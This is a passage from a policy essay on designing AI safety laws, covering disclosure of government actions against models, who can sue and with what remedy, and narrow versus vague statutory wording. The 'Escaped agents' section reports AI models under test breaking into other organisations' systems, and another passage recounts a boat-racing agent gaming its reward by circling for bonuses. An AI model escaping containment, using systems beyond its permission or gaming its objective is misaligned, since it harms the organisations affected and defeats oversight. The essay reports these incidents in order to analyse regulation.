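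Congress had also ordered an audit. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007) concluded that even the classified totals were too low. The auditors examined 77 case files in four field offices and found 17% more letters than the FBI's central database listed for those cases. Staff had entered almost 4,600 requests too late for the reports to Congress, and no later report included them. Faulty entries kept another 477 out, in some cases because a default setting recorded the number of requests as zero. Because a malfunction had destroyed some of the data, the auditors could only estimate that the database lacked about 8,850 requests, or 6% of the total for 2003 to 2005.

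Misuse was also more common than the FBI's own reports showed. Over those three years, its field offices reported 26 possible violations to headquarters. In the 77 files alone, the auditors found 22 more that nobody had reported. They found no criminal misconduct, and many of the reported violations were slips such as a mistyped phone number. More seriously, a headquarters unit had demanded records from three phone companies in more than 700 "exigent letters", which cited an emergency, often when there was none.

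The auditors also asked how often prosecutors had used information from the letters in criminal cases. Officials couldn't answer, because nobody had labelled the information when it entered the FBI's databases. Without such labels, an agency can't report when information is used for a new purpose.

The FBI's *Response to DOJ Inspector General's Report* (2007) defended national security letters as an "indispensable investigative tool". The FBI stopped using exigent letters, began keeping signed copies of national security letters, and built a system to issue and count them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Use of National Security Letters* (2008) reported significant progress but concluded that it was too early to know whether the changes would solve the problems. In 2015 Congress required the Director of National Intelligence to publish the number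 of letters and requests every year. The totals are now better, but outsiders still can't see what any one letter was for.

The auditors found problems that the totals had not shown because they examined the case files themselves. Congress had received wrong numbers for years, all from one FBI database, and had no other figures to check them against.

### The unpublished review framework

The White House says it finished its voluntary framework for reviewing AI models by the 1 August 2026 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right had asked for its release.

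On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

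Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages and included the seven-page framework. Its grounds included national security, confidential business information and legal privilege.

In such lawsuits the government normally has to describe each record it withholds. Its list of withheld records included 28 messages to AI companies identifying "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release. The public learned from this list that officials were approving who could have early access. The list also shows that the government can disclose the date and subject of a decision while keeping the details secret.

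In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable. She asks what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will be told. Conner also asks who has access to the framework and whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the executive order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with trusted partners, so the public might never get the model.

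The Center for American Progress says the administration could, for example, secretly give the Republican National Committee access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that it has done so, but outsiders would have no way to tell.

De Mooy proposes a compromise modelled on export control. For decades the government published the strength of encryption that required a licence, so companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise name the capabilities that lead to a review and keep the tests secret. Some of the framework's seven pages may contain details that would help an attacker, but it is hard to see how publishing a deadline or a right of appeal would.

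### What California and the EU must publish

SB 53 requires a lot of publication, mostly by developers. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents, and from 2027 the Attorney General must publish a similar one on whistleblowers' reports, but neither summary has to cover the sharing of information with other agencies. This gap matters less than it would elsewhere, because California can't halt a model under SB 53 and the Attorney General has to go to court to get a fine.

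The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. But the articles on information requests, evaluations and market restrictions don't require it to publish what it does under them, even afterwards. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions. Users would notice if a popular chatbot vanished, but they might never hear of an evaluation or of commitments a developer made to end one.

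### When a record could help an attacker

Supporters of strong safety powers have good reason to worry about publication. Suppose an agency halts a model because it explains how to grow a pathogen when the user disguises the question as a school exercise. If the public record describes the disguise, many people will try it, probably on other models too. Attackers can learn which model is worth stealing even from a notice that gives only "biological risk" as the reason.

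The agency could withhold dangerous details until the developer has fixed the flaw, but for no more than 90 days unless an outsider approves an extension. It needn't delay reporting the halt itself, since customers will notice it. Announcing a demand for documents could damage a developer that has done nothing wrong, so the agency could publish the record of that demand when it closes the inquiry, or after six months if the inquiry is still open.

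Some details will stay dangerous for longer, so the agency will also need to redact. It shouldn't make the final decision on what to remove, because officials may want to hide mistakes as well as secrets. The Justice Department decided which parts of the 2007 audit were classified. A fuller version of two pages about a letter in a North Carolina terrorism investigation became public only in 2016, after *The New York Times* sued. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual reports* section on surveillance orders, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence review the figures before Congress receives them, although both officials oversee agencies that do the surveillance. A judge or an inspector general with a security clearance would be a better reviewer.

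A legislative committee can receive the full report in secret, but this helps only if its members can check it. Congress could not check the classified totals on national security letters. The committee therefore needs technical staff and the right to have auditors inspect the agency's files. Opposition members should have the same access, because the president's allies may prefer not to ask questions.

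De Mooy would let the government classify technical findings, but "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". Disclosing those three facts is a sensible minimum for a halt.

### A one-page record

The record below is for an invented use of the narrow suspension power drafted earlier.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number | 2028-03 |
| Power used | Suspension of a release |
| Developer and model | Larkfield AI, Larkfield 4 |
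| Dates | 9 to 17 March |
| Listed danger | Expert-level help with a biological weapon |
| Evidence | Trial with 40 volunteers; pathogen and prompts withheld |
| People responsible | Head of testing proposed the suspension; panel made the finding, 5 votes to 0; director signed |
| Milder measures tried | Developer had 72 hours to add a filter; filter failed a second test |
| Similar models | Two rivals' models gave weaker help; both developers got warnings (2028-01 and 2028-02) |
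| Contacts from outside the agency | Trade ministry telephoned on 6 March about the release date |
| Information shared | Warning to the health ministry; nothing to the police |
| Outcome | Release allowed after the developer replaced the filter |
| Court challenge | None |
| Redactions | Two details, until 15 June; inspector general approved |

Each record has a sequential number so that readers can spot a missing one. Warnings are numbered too, and cases in which the panel refuses to make a finding should be as well, just as judges report the wiretap applications they deny. Without those entries, a developer could not compare its treatment with that of others.

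Most of the fields take a name, a date or an action, because these are harder to fake than a recited finding, such as the one in the Anthropic case about less intrusive measures. An official could still lie, but an auditor could check the entry against the file.

The developer would file a shorter notice, giving only the date, the power and the model. The statute would have to stop the agency from forbidding these notices, or the list of them would be as empty as the public record of national security letters once was. If that list differed from the agency's own, the inspector general would investigate.

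De Mooy writes, "A transparency obligation that carries no consequence is a suggestion." She proposes that failures to report be referred to an inspector general or Congress, and that legislators be required to decide whether to renew the scheme if failures are repeated. For suspensions, the statute could impose a faster consequence by ending the order after three days unless the agency has published the record.

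Officials could avoid the reporting requirements by asking a developer to hold back a model instead of ordering it to. The White House made such a request to OpenAI in June 2026. The statute should therefore count a request as a use of the power and give it a number. If an official made the request by telephone and kept no record, the only record would be the developer's own notice, and a developer that wanted to stay on good terms with the government might not file one.

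## Who can go to court, and with what remedy

A developer's notice may be the only public trace of an improper request, and it helps only if somebody can take it to a court with the power to act. A challenger has to find out that an official used the power, have standing, find a court with jurisdiction, obtain evidence the government may want to keep secret, and win a remedy in time for it to matter. Failing at any of these steps defeats the challenge, and the strikers in the earlier example would probably not find out that the power had been used.

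### Likely to be watched, but unable to prove it

On the day Section 702 became law in 2008, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued to have it struck down. They often spoke to people abroad who were likely to interest American intelligence agencies, such as the families of terrorism suspects. Some had started flying overseas for conversations they were afraid to have by phone.

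In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that none of the plaintiffs had standing, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that, for the plaintiffs to be harmed, the government would have to target their contacts and choose Section 702 to do it, the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court would have to approve, the interception would have to succeed, and it would have to pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. The majority thought this too speculative. It also refused to count the cost of flights the plaintiffs took to avoid surveillance, because anyone could then create standing by spending money to guard against a feared harm.

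Alito reasoned that because the government had other ways to intercept the same calls, the plaintiffs could not show that any interception would happen under Section 702. The odd result is that the more overlapping powers a government has, the harder it is to challenge any one of them before officials use it.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, Breyer (2013), dissenting with three colleagues, thought the interception was "as likely to take place as are most future events". UC Davis School of Law's *The First of Many Expected Five-Four Rulings at the Supreme Court* points out that the Court never considered whether Section 702 was valid because of the majority's ruling on standing.

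The government had assured the justices that other people would be able to challenge the law, because prosecutors had to tell defendants when they used evidence obtained under it. The Justice Department then discovered that its prosecutors had not been telling them. Prosecutors began notifying defendants in late 2013, which is how Agron Hasbajrami learned about the surveillance. The ACLU did better in its later case against the bulk collection of phone records, but only because a leaked order showed that the NSA was collecting records from the ACLU's phone company.

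### Courts that don't ask for proof

The European Court of Human Rights requires much less of applicants. Roman Zakharov, an editor in St Petersburg, complained that Russian law made phone companies install equipment giving the security service direct access to calls. He couldn't show that anyone had listened to his calls. In *Zakharov v Russia* (2015), the Court let him challenge the law itself, because it could affect every phone user and Russia offered no effective way to complain. If a country does offer one, applicants must show that something about their situation puts them at risk of surveillance. This stricter test gives governments a reason to provide an effective remedy at home.

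Zakharov won, but within two weeks President Putin signed a law that let Russia's Constitutional Court declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable. Generous standing rules can't help much against a government willing to ignore the judgment.

The United Kingdom's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears claims from people who only believe that an agency has spied on them. It can demand the agency's files and read them in secret. If the agency will neither confirm nor deny the surveillance, the Tribunal can assume that it happened and hold a public hearing on whether it would have been lawful. In 2015 the Tribunal found that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had kept some of Amnesty International's messages for too long. Amnesty's American branch had lost a case in Washington two years earlier because it couldn't prove that its messages had been intercepted.

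The Tribunal awarded Amnesty no compensation. It tells people who lose only that it has made no determination in their favour, which can mean either that they were not watched or that they were watched lawfully. In 2016, after a campaign produced more than 600 complaints, the Tribunal also began to require some sign that a complainant was potentially at risk.

An AI statute could use the British model for customers whose conversations an inspector may have copied. American federal courts could not simply adopt it, because their standing rule comes from the Constitution. Congress could achieve a similar result by requiring the agency to notify people once secrecy was no longer necessary. A person with a letter confirming the copying has something definite to sue over.

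### Evidence that only the government can see

The state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. A judge may dismiss the case if it can't go on without that evidence. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the accident report. The justices accepted the air force's claim of secrecy without reading the report. The air force declassified it decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

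Congress created a partial way round this problem in FISA, which allows a judge to examine surveillance material privately and decide whether the surveillance was lawful. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men tried to use that procedure. They alleged that the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques to record people because of their religion. An appeals court held that the FISA procedure replaced the state secrets privilege, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because FISA never mentions the privilege. The Court did not decide whether the government could get the case dismissed. If the drafters of an AI statute want judges to see secret evidence, they should therefore name the privilege and say that the statute overrides it.

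Congress chose a different compromise for supply-chain exclusions under section 4713. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* lets the government show classified information to the judges alone, and bars its release to the company unless the law changes. The judges therefore hear only the government's account of that evidence.

A court can appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to read the secret file and argue against the government. British courts have used such advocates since the late 1990s, and since 2015 the FISA court has normally had to appoint an outside adviser in cases that raise new or significant legal issues. British advocates generally can't discuss the case with their client after reading the file. That would be a serious handicap in a dispute over software, because only the developer's engineers may know that a suspected backdoor is an ordinary logging tool. The court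 should at least be able to order the government to tell the developer the gist of the accusation.

### Four routes for AI measures

A developer's chances depend heavily on which law the official chose, because each law comes with its own route to court.

| | Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Export controls | Commission measures under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
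| Who can sue | A party the agency has notified | Anyone with standing | Anyone with standing | The provider; others only with "direct and individual concern" |
| Where | D.C. Circuit only | Federal trial court | Federal trial court | EU General Court, then the CJEU |
| Can judges review the official's reasons? | Yes | Yes, unless the secretary has restricted disclosure | Mostly not | Yes |
| Can judges suspend the measure? | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if a claim can proceed | Yes, but rarely for financial loss |

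Section 4713 gives a notified company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit and bars every other form of review. Using a single court of appeals saves a step and avoids conflicting rulings. But the court decides the case on an administrative record of the information the official relied on, which will seldom include evidence of the official's own bad motives. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California admitted evidence of pretext from outside the record, including the Pentagon official's "very close" email. Anthropic saw the internal documents behind the designation only after it sued.

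The route was also slow. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the April order in which the judges agreed to speed up the case. The exclusion stayed in force, and the judges ruled 200 days after Anthropic filed its petition. They were not sure at first that they had jurisdiction, because the statute allows review of specific procurement actions and the Department might not have taken one yet. The government also suggested that the judges had no authority to suspend the exclusion. They didn't decide that point, so the next company will have to argue it again.

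Section 3252 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, partly bars court review. If the secretary restricts disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion, no federal court may review the action in a bid protest, the usual way to challenge a contract award. This rewards the wrong behaviour by giving the secretary more protection for hiding the reasons than for explaining them.

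Days after Hegseth's announcement, *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) described several ways around the bar on judicial review. The bar might protect only the decision to keep the reasons secret, not the exclusion itself. It would not cover acts that go beyond the statute, and courts rarely read a statute as excluding constitutional claims unless Congress was clear about it. Hegseth would also struggle to claim that his reasons were secret after posting them on social media.

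Export controls are the hardest to challenge. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts the Commerce Department's export-control functions from the sections of the Administrative Procedure Act on public comment and judicial review. The previous export law had the same exemption, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000). Cordell, in *Judicial Review under the Export Administration Act of 1979*, asked whether it was time to let exporters go to court.

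A company can still argue that an export order violates the Constitution or clearly exceeds the statute, so a judge could probably have decided whether using a model from abroad counts as an export. But the judge could not have applied the ordinary test of whether Lutnick's reasons for the June order made sense, the test that seriously undermined the Pentagon's designation in California.

In the EU, a provider has two months to challenge a decision by the Commission. It may first have to show that a "request" under Article 93 is a binding act, though the fine for ignoring one suggests that it is. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Suing doesn't suspend the measure, and the court's president usually refuses to suspend one over financial loss, because the EU can pay damages later. By contrast, the D.C. Circuit treated Anthropic's losses as irreparable because the company had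 no way to recover them, but it decided that the military's interests outweighed them.

### When a model disappears

The developer of a withdrawn model has the clearest injury and the best evidence, but may not want to sue. It may hope to get the model back through negotiation, as Anthropic did in June, or it may have other business with the same officials. Customers have less to fear from the regulator.

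Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government over the June order. The Californian startup makes AI tools for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, according to TechSpot. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model and reports its argument that the government had exceeded its powers under export law.

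Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic alone, and Anthropic chose to switch the model off for everybody. The government could therefore argue that Anthropic caused Legion's American staff to lose access. That argument is much weaker for its Canadian staff, whom the letter specifically covered. The Supreme Court has also allowed companies to challenge rules imposed on others. In 2025 it let fuel producers contest emission rules for carmakers because the rules were likely to reduce fuel sales.

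Timing was a bigger problem for Legion, because Lutnick lifted the remaining controls about a week after Legion sued. Courts normally dismiss a case as moot once the government has withdrawn the challenged measure. Legion could reply that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Judge Lin accepted a similar argument from Anthropic, because it was not "absolutely clear" that the Pentagon would not repeat its conduct.

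Users can sometimes win a case that a company might hesitate to bring. Three people who made TikTok videos for a living brought the 2020 case in Philadelphia, and the judge blocked the ban at their request. Somebody who has built a business on a chatbot could make a comparable claim. A researcher who loses access halfway through a study also suffers a real loss, but it is difficult to value. People who used the model for free would probably have to rely on a First Amendment right to receive information, and courts have not settled whether that right covers a chatbot's answers.

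None of these people could have petitioned under section 4713, which allows only a notified party to do so. Trade associations for contractors whose products depended on Claude told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". In the D.C. Circuit, the associations could only file a brief supporting Anthropic, and that gave them no right to a remedy or an appeal.

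### Letting more people in

A legislature can include an express right of action, a clause that states who may sue and for what. For an order withdrawing a model, the clause could allow suits by the developer, customers with a contract and researchers who had approved access.

In the United States, however, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even with the clause. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. Congress had given them all a right to sue, but the Supreme Court allowed damages over the false flags only for the 1,853 whose reports the company had sent to other businesses. A customer whose chat logs reached the police would have a stronger case than one whose logs the agency had only stored badly.

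Fixed damages help people who can prove a breach but not the amount of their loss. Under section 7431 of the US tax code, a taxpayer can recover at least $1,000 from the government for each unlawful disclosure of tax information. If the IRS unlawfully disclosed all 47,289 addresses it sent to ICE, the minimum damages would total about $47 million. The government is not liable if it misread the law in good faith, which gives agencies a reason to obtain a favorable legal opinion before disclosing information.

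The Privacy Act sets minimum damages of $1,000 for "a person entitled to recovery". In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a man whose Social Security number the government had exposed had to prove some actual loss before he could get the minimum. A drafter who wants to cover people who can't prove a loss should write that they can recover "without proof of loss".

Associations can sue for people who lack the time, money or courage to do it themselves. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person ask a qualified non-profit body to act for them, and lets member states allow such bodies to sue without being asked. In 2022 the CJEU held that a German consumer group could sue Meta without identifying any particular person whose data Meta had misused. An American association usually has to name at least one member with a concrete injury, which it can't do when nobody knows whom an agency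 has watched.

Whistleblowers can reveal hidden uses. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect AI workers who report security flaws, breaches of federal law or a failure to deal with serious dangers, if they reasonably believe what they report. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the Department had not decided within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court.

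Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* praises this route because an unfriendly department could delay a case but not hold it indefinitely. The article admits that the department could still rush out a badly reasoned decision before the deadline. Six months is also a long time for a worker to wait without a job. A similar deadline would suit complaints to an AI safety agency, but complaints about an order that keeps a product off the market should be decided within days. The bill is meant for workers in the industry, so an inspector who saw the agency misuse its files would need protection from another law.

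### Stalling an urgent order

Supporters of strong safety powers can fairly reply that if hundreds of customers can sue, one will find a sympathetic judge, and a dangerous model could stay on sale while lawyers argue about procedure. A developer could also encourage its customers to sue one after another.

The Congressional Research Service's *Government Contract Bid Protests* explains that under American procurement law, a company protesting to the Government Accountability Office usually gets an automatic stay, which stops the agency from awarding or carrying out the contract in the meantime. The Department of Defense (2016), which had an interest as a frequent defendant, complained that a company could lose there and then start again in the Court of Federal Claims, which "greatly hindered" a quick resolution. An automatic stay would be a mistake for an AI safety order, because developers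 would sue immediately just to keep their models online.

An order can stay in force while it is being challenged, though. Even AFPI, which sided with the Pentagon and disagreed with Lin's ruling, accepted that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". When a court does block a measure, the government may still have milder options. In March, Lin (2026) left the Department free to replace Claude with another supplier. The government never sought an emergency stay of her injunction, and in August she noted that it had shown no harm after five months under the injunction.

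An order under the narrow suspension power drafted earlier could stay in force while a single designated court reviewed it on a fixed timetable. The agency would file its evidence within a day of the suspension, the developer and a cleared advocate would answer by the fifth day, and the judges would rule by the eighth. If they needed longer, the suspension would still end on the fourteenth day, and the agency could not renew it without the court's approval. Customers could join the case but not start another one elsewhere. This timetable is fast but not impossible, since the Supreme Court heard the TikTok case on 10 January 2025 and decided it a week later.

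Some developers would lose two weeks of sales to a mistaken order. Compensation would be fairer to them than a stay, and it would be safer for the public because the model would remain offline until the judges had looked at the evidence. But an agency with a small budget might hesitate to halt a model that earns millions of dollars a day if the compensation came out of that budget. A legislature could reduce that risk by paying from general funds, capping the amount and compensating only developers against whom the agency had no reasonable evidence.

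A claim for money also keeps a case from becoming moot. Most fourteen-day orders would expire before an appeals court could hear the case, and the government could then argue that there was nothing left to decide. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that even a request for one dollar in nominal damages was enough to continue a case over a violation that had already ended. A statute that allowed a developer to claim a small fixed sum for an unlawful suspension would let judges decide whether officials had misused the power, before those officials used it again.

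## The costs of narrow drafting and the doubt that text can bind

A quick hearing does little for a developer if the statute lets an official act on almost any ground. Judges need tight wording to apply, but tight wording has costs of its own. The argument for accepting them has four premises:

1. AI safety powers will pass to officials whom their authors do not trust.
2. Vague terms let those officials choose their targets.
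3. Closer wording makes misuse more costly.
4. That gain is worth more than the flexibility it gives up.

### The fully loaded bazooka

Power changes hands in a democracy. Asterisk advises drafters to assume that "one's allies will not be in power forever", and notes that President Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order in his first week back in office. Later officials with different fears will read a vague power differently, even if they are decent people.

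In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that vagueness is dangerous. He wrote in March 2026, soon after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. He argues that a regulator built on the vocabulary of AI risk would hand "a power hungry leader a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could call a model manipulative for telling users that the government's tariffs are misguided, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. If its developer had trained it to refuse illegal orders, they could call that an "autonomy risk".

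The last example is the most troubling because a conscientious model and an uncontrolled one may both refuse instructions. Six months later, the D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument when it held that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude by openly training it to refuse certain tasks. Patel also points out that the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic with two statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, and he expects worse from a law aimed directly at AI.

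But the terms he cites are not equally vague. California gives "catastrophic risk" a closed definition, and a chatbot that criticises tariffs does not meet it. His complaint applies better to the EU's reference to "the society as a whole". The essay shows how officials could abuse undefined words, but it does not settle whether drafters can define them well enough.

Patel admits that he doesn't know how to design AI regulation that would not tempt a government to take control. He also accepts that companies face a real coordination problem, since a company that pays for safeguards when its rivals don't will fall behind. He would ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and restrict the government's own use of AI. His list of banned uses would work much like a closed trigger, but it would mostly apply after someone had committed the banned act. Prosecutors could charge a person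 who released a pathogen, whereas a power to halt the model might have kept that person from getting the instructions.

### When a precise rule misses its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, explains how narrow wording can also fail. Legislators often can't turn their purpose into a workable rule, so they regulate a proxy that is easier to check. A speed limit, for example, is a proxy for safe driving. Misspecification happens when the proxy fails to serve the purpose, because of careless drafting or a change in technology.

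LawAI borrowed the idea from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by racing. Instead, the system drove in circles to pick up bonuses and never finished the course.

A misspecified law can cover too little. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties. It expected digital tape to become the standard and left music stored on computer hard drives out of a key definition. Later that decade, a court held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player because the player copied its music from a computer. The judges acknowledged that their reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

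Statutory text can also cover too much. In 2011 Nevada defined driverless cars so broadly that ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance qualified, and the state had to replace the law. Read literally, the federal computer crime statute made it an offence to check social media at work against an employer's rules. An appeals court read the statute more narrowly because crimes that nearly everyone commits "invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". Patel has the same fear about vague words, so misspecification is not only an argument for giving officials more room.

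Updating a rule helps if its proxy still tracks what the rule is meant to control. In 1991 American export controls defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the threshold six times between 1994 and 2000, finally to 85 billion. By then buyers could outperform most supercomputers by linking many ordinary computers, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

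AI laws already rely on a similar proxy, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Frazier and Reddie (2025) object that small models can do harm in sensitive settings. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats the threshold as a first filter that should lead to closer scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating the threshold.

A drafter can allow that kind of flexibility with little harm. If an agency lowers a computing threshold, it can test more models, but it still can't treat criticism of tariffs as a danger. The legislature can therefore let the agency define a frontier model while keeping the list of harms closed. The agency should have to apply any new threshold to every developer, or it could choose a number that covers only one.

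LawAI suggests a purpose clause, which states what the law is for and may tell judges to read every provision in a way that serves that aim. Such a clause could have saved the royalty law. In a safety statute, though, a minister could use it to argue that the list of dangers covers whatever threatens the public. Drafters should apply the clause to the definition of a frontier model but exempt the list of dangers.

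### Escaped agents and the research exemption

The EU is now arguing about a misspecified rule in its own AI Act. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. The drafters assumed that outsiders need protection only once a model is released. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and that Google reported a similar incident in September.

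In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had sent its first information requests to providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one topic was whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a legal dispute reported by Euronews, in which Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests.

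An unnamed Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

Specialists disagree about what the exemption covers. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because of it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the breach but developers may not have to report future incidents. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't apply to models they keep in-house.

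The scope of the exemption depends on what counts as putting a model into service. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, sees an argument that the Act applies once a developer releases a system to its own staff. The exemption would then cover only work done before that release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also treats internal use as enough for the Act to apply in some cases, but accepts that experiments before that point do not by themselves make it apply.

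The date of the escape could also matter. The Next Web reports that the OpenAI models included Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July. Article 2(8) would not exempt tests of Sol after its release in the EU, but the lawyers' objection assumes the incidents happened earlier.

Stanciuc reports that the Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. If judges accept the Commission's reading, the AI Office will be able to deal with the kind of incident that alarms safety researchers, but developers will depend on an official's assurance that the Office will not interfere with ordinary tests. If judges reject it, the Office may have to wait until a dangerous model goes on sale before acting.

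The EU could fix this and keep the exemption precise by ending it whenever a model under test enters a computer system that its developer has no permission to use. A court could check whether that had happened, and ordinary research would stay protected. The drawback of narrow drafting is that someone has to think of such a condition, and legislators usually do so only after an incident.

### Radical optionality

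Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, think that AI might transform society within ten years and that nobody can predict how. They therefore propose that governments avoid heavy regulation now but build the capacity to regulate well later. Hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits for proof of danger may start too late.

They argue for almost unlimited spending on this preparation, because even a small improvement in how the transition goes would justify paying for a measure that had a 95% chance of being wasted. Their list includes reporting duties, model evaluations, better pay for government experts, whistleblower protection and security standards for laboratories.

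They also favour flexible definitions. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold much faster than the legislature could pass another bill.

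Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan because of the danger of abuse. They see the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an apparent abuse of such powers. But they also observe that in a real emergency a government might need to act quickly to exclude a company from military supply chains or make it change a model, and they offer no full solution to this problem.

Their proposal weakens the objection that narrow drafting leaves the government helpless, because an agency can learn a great deal about models without a broad power to halt them. But they underestimate what officials can do with information. They want agencies to share more of it within government, and the police or the tax authority could also use a file that helps in an emergency. Their plan therefore needs the bans on reuse found in tax and census law. They also count on White House oversight to restrain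 agencies, but that offers little protection when the pressure comes from the White House.

### What is the lost flexibility worth?

Invented numbers can make the last premise easier to argue about. Suppose that over ten years officials have a 30% chance of seriously misusing a loosely worded halt power, and a 10% chance with a closely worded one. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe from a danger nobody listed, and that the loose power would halve that chance. Close wording then lowers the chance of misuse by 20 percentage points and raises the chance of such a catastrophe by one percentage point.

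On these numbers, narrow drafting is the better choice unless the catastrophe would be more than twenty times as bad as the misuse. An epidemic that killed a hundred thousand people would be far more than twenty times as bad as a spiteful two-week suspension. The comparison is much harder if the misuse is a government permanently deciding what every citizen's AI system may say. People who disagree about narrow drafting often have different kinds of misuse in mind.

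### If the government ignores the text

Narrow drafting isn't worth its costs if it doesn't reduce misuse at all. Patel recalls how the NSA stretched the word "relevant" to cover every American's phone records, and he expects any government to find another name for mass surveillance. He also says officials can hurt an AI company in ways no safety statute would restrict, such as delaying permits for the power stations its data centres need, opening an antitrust case, or pressuring the firms that supply its chips and money.

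Events of the past two decades give him plenty of support. President Bush's surveillance programme ran for more than five years despite FISA's exclusivity clause, and Hegseth merely recited the required finding about milder measures.

Still, officials who want to evade a limit usually have to spend time on it and involve other people. IRS staff resisted ICE for months because they could cite a statute, which is safer than telling a superior that a request is wrong. Treasury officials found someone more willing to comply, but they left evidence that judges later used.

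A legal deadline can also force the government to create a record. Asterisk argues that the 180-day limit in the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act is valuable partly because it makes the administration take an official position that the public can examine.

Courts also need statutory text to apply. Judge Lin could compare Hegseth's designation with the statute's words, and importers got their tariffs refunded because IEEPA's list of actions did not include taxing. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic shows that judges may read such words generously. But without them, Anthropic would have had only its constitutional claims, which that court rejected.

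In *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing control over AI, Leicht concedes that no safeguard he proposes is "government-proof under the most adversarial circumstances". But he doubts that most officials are so adversarial, since many would rather not be responsible for AI policy at all and step in because nobody else has. He thinks a statute would make them "think twice before they overreach unilaterally".

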